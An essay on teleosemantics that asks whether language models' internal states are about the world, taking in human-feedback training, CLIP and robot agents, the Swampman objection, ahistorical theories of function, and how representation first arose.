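There is some evidence on the first. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answering questions about capitals added roughly the same vector, or list of numbers, to its internal state each time. When they took the vector from the Poland and Warsaw example and added it while the model was processing "China", the result moved towards "Beijing". Adding the vector often raised the rank of the right city without making it the model's answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

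On the second, Chen and colleagues looked for directions of activity that matched latitude and longitude. When they pushed a model's state for a city away from the city's true position, the model became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Pushing the state towards the true position helped only slightly. Williams has two reservations. The models had been trained only to predict, so by his argument the researchers should have measured whether answers became less probable, not less true. They also tested only the match with geography, not the match with patterns of word use.

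A better experiment would use countries whose names occur most often with a city other than the capital. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a layer of the network to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change improved performance more. If matching the real capitals helped more, even at predicting text, that would be good evidence that the network uses a map of the world as a step towards predicting text.

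The experiment would be like changing the frog's pond, except that researchers could actually run it on a network. It could separate country–capital relations from patterns of words, but not the real capitals from what most writers believe the capitals to be, since these agree almost everywhere in the training text.

### Does human feedback change the answer?

Developers usually train a chatbot further after prediction training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them by criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and developers then use its scores to adjust the chatbot's weights.

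Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on raters' preferences gives the language model a function that concerns the world. Because the raters prefer true answers, training shapes the model partly according to how well its answers match the facts, and the model misrepresents when they do not. Williams agrees that such training selects against false answers because they are false. On this view, a model trained this way would be wrong to keep answering "Warsaw" after Poland's capital had moved.

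Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively marginal procedure should determine whether a system has meaningful states. The abilities that make people ask the question come mostly from prediction training. GPT-3, for example, did better on a range of language tasks than earlier models that had received additional training for those tasks.

On a historical theory, however, a small event can change a function. When the franchise-holder chose the coin tester for Panama, the tester's function changed although nothing inside it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière also now describe later training as increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens the premise that it is marginal.

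A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that human feedback did not create the internal states that lead to true answers if prediction training had already built them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that these states persist through feedback training because they carry useful information. This resembles maintenance selection, so Schwartz's doubt about maintenance selection applies here too. Weights that feedback training does not change persist whether or not they are useful. To show that feedback has given a state a new function, we would need reason to think that the training would have changed the state if the state had led to false answers.

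Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a link to things in the world is what matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. One reason to doubt that human feedback solves it is that more than one description fits what the feedback rewards. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They prefer the true answer in 950 pairs, but in the other 50 they share a mistake and prefer the false one. Training favours the answer they prefer in all 1,000 pairs, so a false answer they prefer improves the model's score as much as a true one.

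Millikan's reasoning that the frog's detector represents food rather than flies also implies that the class relevant to reward is answers that raters approve of, rather than true answers. Even if raters usually approve of answers because they are true, an answer that only looks right to them earns the same reward. The frog's detector, by contrast, spread because of the nutrients it helped the frog get, and a pellet that only looked like food was no use. The developers want true answers, but if their wishes determine the model's function, then its content is derived from their purposes.

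This objection is a serious problem for the claim that the whole model has the function of telling the truth, but less of a problem for the claim that some of its internal states are about the world. Raters know a good deal about capitals and chemistry, so a state that tracked the facts would help to please them, just as tracking the board helped to predict moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also appealed to prompts. A user can show a model some colour names paired with numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour, and the answer is right or wrong about colours. They counted this as a temporary kind of learning, citing work that finds it equivalent to a form of the training procedure. But nothing in the model persists because an earlier answer succeeded, and the user's choice of examples seems to set the standard for a right answer. Any function here therefore seems to come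 from the user's purpose, as a tool's does, rather than from past reward, as in a trained rat.

### Meaning in the words

Grindrod concludes that philosophers have applied the wrong part of teleosemantics. Besides her theory of mental states, Millikan has a theory of language, in which a word or grammatical form has a function because speakers and hearers keep reproducing it, and they keep reproducing it because it benefits both. The declarative form, for instance, has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word has its meaning because it belongs to this line of copies, even if there is no thought in the speaker's mind.

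An ant that happens to trace an English sentence in the sand has not said anything, because the sentence's past uses do not explain the marks. Grindrod argues that past uses do help explain a language model's output, because the model has analysed an enormous record of them and reproduces words according to the factors that led people to use those words. He thinks this distinguishes the model from a simple program that picks each word based only on the one before.

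This is a plausible account of how a model's sentences could be meaningful, and it avoids the difficulties about raters, but it doesn't show that the model's internal states represent what those sentences are about. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" could be a meaningful English sentence when a model produces it, even if nothing inside the model represents Poland. Similarly, a person can pass on a sentence about uranium with very little idea of what uranium is.

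### Images, robots and trained agents

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a network's states are about the world depends on what training has selected those states for. On their view, neither eyes nor a body is necessary or sufficient.

They give the example of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions to tell which caption belongs with which image. It connects pictures with words, but its training rewarded only correct matching, so they find no function in it that concerns the things in the pictures. The robot system SayCan uses a language model to turn a request such as "bring me an apple" into a list of simple steps, which another part of the system carries out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never altered the language model, so the robot's body does not help give the language model's states their content.

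They accept a third system, which Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room. An agent explored the room and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" when it looked at an unfamiliar object. The experimenters then moved everything and told the agent to pick up a dax. It was rewarded if it picked up the right object. In the later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent robots whose training connects images, movements and results. Some of these robots' internal states persist because they help the robots choose actions that bring about a certain outcome.

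These agents are more like the rat at its lever than a language model is, because their actions affect whether they succeed, and training adjusts them accordingly. But they also share the rat's problem, since if every dax in the simulated room had been the only red object there, the agent's reward would have fitted "dax" and "red thing" equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a network's contents may be partly or wholly alien to us, because it may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. In that case, the right description might be neither "dax" nor "red thing", and it might have no short equivalent in English.

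## Is a selection history necessary for thought, and is it enough?

Evolution, learning and training all take time, so if content depends on functions that come from such processes, a creature with no past can have no thoughts. Donald Davidson described such a creature in 1987, and the example has become the best-known objection to teleosemantics. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) opens with Davidson's passage. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house and appears to carry on writing philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference.

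### What Swampman lacks

Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts or mean anything by the sounds he makes. Davidson's theory of content was historical but did not involve functions. Teleosemantics reaches the same conclusion about Swampman in three steps.

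1. A part has a selected function only if earlier items of its type did something that explains why the part is there.
2. Nothing in Swampman has such a past. He has no ancestors, he has learned nothing, and nobody designed or copied him. So none of his parts has a function.
3. A state has content only if it has a function, or if the mechanisms that make or use it do. So none of Swampman's states has content.

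It also follows that Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood, and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Suppose that lightning had copied Joan just as she mistook the fox for a cat. Joan's belief would be false, but on this view her replica's brain state, though exactly the same as hers, would be neither true nor false. Dennett similarly thought that the first response of a coin tester sent to Panama by accident would mean nothing.

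How long Swampman would remain without content depends on the theory's account of learning. If neural selection confers functions, as Garson holds, it could do so in Swampman's brain too, so he might have states about the contents of his fridge within days. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that his thoughts have no meaning when he appears, but that his brain soon adjusts them to his surroundings. Content seems harder for him to acquire on Millikan's account. A newly learned state can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, as a pattern on an octopus's skin derives its function from the mechanism that selection favoured for producing camouflage, but Swampman's learning mechanisms have no function to pass on.

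Many people cannot believe that Swampman has no thoughts. But teleosemanticists agree that he has the same brain chemistry as Davidson and would talk just as he did. They can also grant him "narrow content", if that means whatever content exact duplicates must share. They deny only that his states are true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, in the ordinary way.

### Could the intuition be mistaken?

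Millikan and Neander hold that anyone who credits Swampman with thoughts is wrong. Neander also offers an explanation for the mistake. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection, so we habitually attribute a function to anything organised in that way. This habit works for real eyes but misleads us about Swampman's, and perhaps about his thoughts too.

Millikan and Neander compare the case of Swampman with that of water. In 1700 someone could easily have imagined water that was not H₂O. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think this person would have been imagining something impossible, because "water" already referred to whatever underlying stuff explained the look and behaviour of the familiar liquid, and that stuff was H₂O. Millikan and Neander argue that, in the same way, Swampman is possible but a Swampman with thoughts only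 seems possible.

A history is external to the thing that has it, unlike the structure of water. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology already has kinds that depend on history, including offspring and species.

The comparison with water has a more serious weakness. Being H₂O explains the behaviour that led people to call something water. But we credit Davidson with thoughts mostly because of his behaviour, and Swampman behaves in the same way without the history. A teleosemanticist can reply that history explains why Davidson's states fit his surroundings so well. Selection and learning produced that fit in Davidson, whereas in Swampman it is an enormous fluke. This is a real difference, but it is less obvious that it separates thinking from not thinking.

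### A claim about the actual world

Papineau does not dispute the intuition that Swampman would have thoughts. But Swampman is a merely possible being, and Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about the actual world. Very roughly, the claim is that the states which in fact have content are states with a certain kind of selection history. Similarly, a gas boiler can be what heats a building even though an electric heater could have done so.

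If Swampman would have beliefs, then something he shares with Davidson makes him a believer, and it cannot be history, because Swampman has none. We should then be able to say what belief is without mentioning selection, just as we can say what heating is without mentioning gas. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson have tried to show that Papineau's version collapses into analytical functionalism, roughly the view that by "belief" we mean a state with a certain role in causing behaviour. Schulte argues that a teleosemanticist who wants to reduce content to something more basic cannot admit the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts. If content could occur without selection, it would not consist in a history of selection.

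Other critics think such creatures may actually exist. Some point to actual cases they consider similar to Swampman, and another argues that the objection needs only that, for all we know, there are some. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* observes that gas atoms pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe they will briefly spell out "1+1=2". A replica of a person is vastly less probable, but in a large enough universe there might be one. It would be odd if a theory of what frogs represent depended on the size of the universe. Millikan and Neander's reply therefore seems safer, at least for anyone who wants to know what content is.

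### If Swampman is conscious

Many philosophers think that what you experience at any moment depends only on your physical state then. If so, Swampman is conscious as soon as he exists, provided that Davidson was conscious when the lightning struck. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

Dretske denied that experience depends only on a creature's present physical state. This removes the difficulty, but it seems to imply that Swampman would feel nothing if he burned his hand. That is much harder to accept than the claim that he isn't thinking about Davidson's friends. Neander and Papineau hold that a creature can be conscious without having genuine intentional states. Swampman could then have the sensation of red, but the sensation would not be accurate or inaccurate about anything. This view is less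 startling, though it requires describing experience without mentioning how things seem to be.

### Functions without a past

Some teleosemanticists avoid these difficulties by dropping history from the account of function, but they need something to replace it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* accepts that if a thing could have meaning just by looking as though something had shaped it to match the facts, the "1+1=2" in the gas would mean something. The main proposals therefore require that the thing benefit an organism.

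Nanay has a further reason for dropping history, the circularity he finds in attempts to define types of trait. In *A Modal Theory of Function* (2010) he defines the function of an individual trait without mentioning types. A trait has the function of doing F if its doing F would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A heart that has stopped is not helping anyone, but it would help if it pumped, so pumping is still its function. The same is true of Swampman's heart from the first moment. (He has no relatives, but he could have children.)

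Many things would help an organism, however. Some adults cannot digest milk and might do better if they could, which seems to imply that their digestive systems are malfunctioning, although the condition is normal for people of their ancestry. Nanay limits the functions by considering only situations fairly close to the actual one, and allows that the right description of a function depends partly on what we are trying to explain. Hundertmark remarks in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) that this suits teleosemantics badly, because an interest in explaining something is itself an intentional state. Artiga concludes in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions* (2014) that the property Nanay defines is not the one scientists attribute when they say that a trait has a function. *Proper functions* argues more generally that such theories either leave no room for malfunction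 or produce too many functions. It considers Nanay's circle potentially harmless, but finds a regress in the reliance on types and proposes a historical theory of individual traits.

In *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014), Nanay uses his definition in a theory of content that covers only what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its location, size and weight so that you know where to reach, how wide to open your hand and how hard to lift. Such a state represents a property if carrying information about that property would contribute to your fitness.

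Gualtiero Piccinini defines a function as a regular contribution to an organism's goals. These are objective biological goals, such as surviving, developing, reproducing and helping others, especially relatives, and an organism can have them without having any purpose in mind. Whether a contribution is regular depends on a population, which may include past members, so the theory is less historical than Neander's but not entirely free of history. On Piccinini's view, a sensory state has the content that p if the system producing it has the function of making it carry the information that p and the state can guide behaviour with respect to p.

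Neither theory obviously settles what the frog's mental state represents, because information about flies, about food and about small, dark, moving things would each contribute to the frog's fitness and goals.

### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark argues that theories that don't appeal to selection history face a dilemma because they require parts of the brain to have certain dispositions. Nanay's theory requires a system disposed to increase the animal's fitness when a representation carries the right information. Timothy Schroeder, Hundertmark's other main target, holds that a thing gets a function when some system regulates it towards a goal state, as the body regulates its temperature. On Schroeder's theory, a visual state can represent a wall only if the visual system is disposed to change the state when no wall is there.

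To decide whether something has a disposition, we have to know which circumstances to hold fixed. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because we ignore the film and ask what would happen under standard conditions. A knight in armour arguably isn't vulnerable, because we hold the armour fixed. Hundertmark asks whether we should hold an animal's actual body and surroundings fixed, like the armour, or ignore them, like the film.

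Suppose they are like the armour. If we blindfold a healthy person, her visual system can no longer correct its states, so on Schroeder's theory they lose their content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where the keepers decide whether it survives and reproduces. Nothing the animal does affects its fitness, so none of its pragmatic representations has any content. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere bodily movements, so the animal would not be acting when it walks over to its food. Hundertmark could accept this result for a conscious patient with total locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even the eyes, but not for an animal that is plainly doing things.

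Now suppose the actual body and surroundings are like the film, so that we ignore the blindfold and the keepers. The standard conditions will include light, healthy eyes connected to healthy muscles, and surroundings in which behaviour matters. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible reason for calling these conditions standard is that everything works as designed in them, and that "design" in biology refers to a history, usually one of selection. If so, the theory is historical after all, and Swampman's states again have no content.

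The first half of this argument is convincing, because putting on a blindfold should not deprive a person's visual states of content. The second half is less convincing, because a standard need not come from design. Sugar wrapped in cling film is still soluble, since being wrapped is not a standard condition for solubility, yet nobody designed sugar to dissolve. Perhaps the standard conditions for an organism are those in which a body with its present structure can keep itself alive, and Swampman's structure would determine these just as well as Davidson's. Hundertmark allows for this kind of reply, but says that its defenders need to specify the conditions. Their account would have to explain why Joe's damaged pineal gland is a defect and not just part of his present structure. Historical theories can use Millikan's Normal conditions to explain this.

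Hundertmark finds it more promising to base functions on types, as Piccinini does. A blindfolded person's visual system then keeps its function, because visual systems regularly help their owners. But if descent determines the type, Swampman's visual system does not belong to it. If structure does, Swampman's belongs, but Nanay's malformed hearts become a problem, because they are still hearts despite their abnormal structure. So the dilemma seems to succeed against Nanay and Schroeder as their theories stand. It does not refute every theory without history, but it does show how much an account of standard conditions would have to explain.

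### The phylogeny fallacy

In 1990 Lickliter and Berry named the "phylogeny fallacy", the mistake of explaining how an individual develops or works by describing how its population evolved. Saying only that a newborn's startle reflex evolved, for example, does not explain how the baby's nervous system came to produce it. Rama (2024) argues in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* that teleosemantics based on selected effects risks making the same mistake.

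Rama's argument is about why a thing has states with content at all, not why a state has one content rather than another. When a drug makes someone misperceive the plant on his balcony, the drug, not his ancestry, explains the mistake. Human hands also evolved by natural selection, but they aren't about anything, so selection can't distinguish a belief from a hand. Swampman has all of Davidson's present properties, and according to Rama the theory gives no way to identify which of them make Davidson a thinker. Rama thinks that teleosemanticists can fill this gap only by appealing to inherited information, as in talk of "genetically programmed" systems, and that doing so commits the fallacy. He sketches an alternative that would trace how the mechanisms of development changed along a lineage.

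A teleosemanticist can answer by separating the cause of a mistake from what makes it a mistake. The metal in a forged coin may explain why a machine rejects it, but the coin is a forgery because of where it came from. Similarly, the drug explains why the man's brain went into a certain state, and history explains why that state was wrong. Teleosemanticists also don't have to say that selection is enough for thought. Millikan requires a signal between a producer and a consumer, which is a present arrangement of parts. A hand was selected for, but it is not such a signal. Rama demands that the difference between thinkers and other things lie in their present properties, but anyone who holds a historical theory rejects that demand from the start, so it is not a neutral test.

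This answer leaves part of the complaint unresolved. Most of us suppose that Joan puts out a saucer of milk because she believes there is a cat in the garden. Her replica would put one out too, without believing anything, so the content of Joan's state seems to make no difference to what she does. Several other critics have made this objection. Teleosemanticists can say that content explains why behaviour succeeds, and why the states that guide it have persisted, rather than why a particular arm moves. That is a reasonable role for content, but a smaller one than we ordinarily give it.

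### Are selected functions too common?

The Swampman case suggests that a history of selection is not necessary for thought. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that functions of the sort teleosemantics relies on are not enough for representation either. He thinks we should attribute representations to an organism only if doing so helps with a distinctively psychological explanation. But he says teleosemantic theories attribute them to plants, bacteria and other very simple organisms, where they explain nothing. For example, once we know how the magnets in Dretske's bacteria turn them and why selection favoured the magnets, saying that the bacteria represent the direction of the sediment seems to add nothing.

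Burge is right that some of these theories attribute representations to very simple organisms. Millikan's arguably implies that all living things have them, and even Shea's, which requires robust and stabilised outcomes, seems to include many plants and bacteria. Artiga accepts this consequence. He argues that Burge begs the question by assuming that representations explain nothing in simple organisms, and he has tried to show what they do explain.

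Other teleosemanticists add a condition to exclude the simplest organisms. Schulte follows Burge, who regards perceptual constancy as the mark of organisms that represent. For Schulte, a sensory state counts as a representation only if the system that produces it has a constancy mechanism, and other kinds of representation depend on sensory ones. Ewert's toads probably meet this condition, because cells in their tectum respond to an object's real size. Patrick Butlin instead requires the consumer to be "active", which means that one process in it generates behaviour and another fits that behaviour to conditions in the environment. A mechanism that a signal merely switches on would presumably fail.

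Schulte has a better reason for his condition than that it picks out the right organisms. Constancy also figures in his account of why a state is about an object and not about the light. If nothing in an organism stays the same while the stimulation varies, there is less reason to say that the organism represents a distant object. Bennett's sea creature gives some support to Butlin's condition, because we could describe its tentacle-waving completely as a response to a chemical. Neither condition replaces selection, since the states of a constancy mechanism can be wrong only if the mechanism has a function.

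### How signals first came into use

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first came to have representations. Large language models prompted the question, but the argument does not depend on whether these models have representations. Wu is interested in states that stand for something, that can be wrong, and that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they stand for. Wu argues that teleosemantics and several other theories of mind can explain where such states came from only by starting with a system that already has them.

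Wu grants that natural selection does not involve representation, but argues that teleosemantics presupposes representation when it appeals to the organised use of signals. On a teleosemantic theory, a state gets content because selection favoured it for guiding behaviour, and this requires a system that was already using the state as a guide. If we ask where that system came from, the answer will mention an earlier system that used earlier states, and so on. Wu distinguishes this regress from the ordinary incompleteness of any theory and compares it to citing genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared.

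The regress appears to stop once we describe an early case. Suppose that in some ancient animal, a shadow happens to release a chemical that happens to make a muscle twitch. At this stage the chemical has no function, and nothing uses it as a guide in any sense that involves content. But animals that twitch in shadows escape predators more often, so the connection spreads. In their descendants, the chemical's function is to set off a twitch when a predator is near, and a passing cloud can wrongly trigger the twitch. The account starts with causation and never assumes a system that already represents something.

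Wu could answer that this explains how a function arose but not why having it counts as representing something. Wu also requires that failure count as failure within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer. The twitching animal cannot register that the shadow was only a cloud. But this objection is close to Burge's complaint that such functions are too simple, and it no longer shows that the explanation is circular. Constancy mechanisms and active consumers could also have evolved in small steps, because Schulte and Butlin describe them by what they do, not by what their states mean. Getting from a twitch to Joan's belief about a cat would take many more such steps, and teleosemanticists have described few of them in detail.
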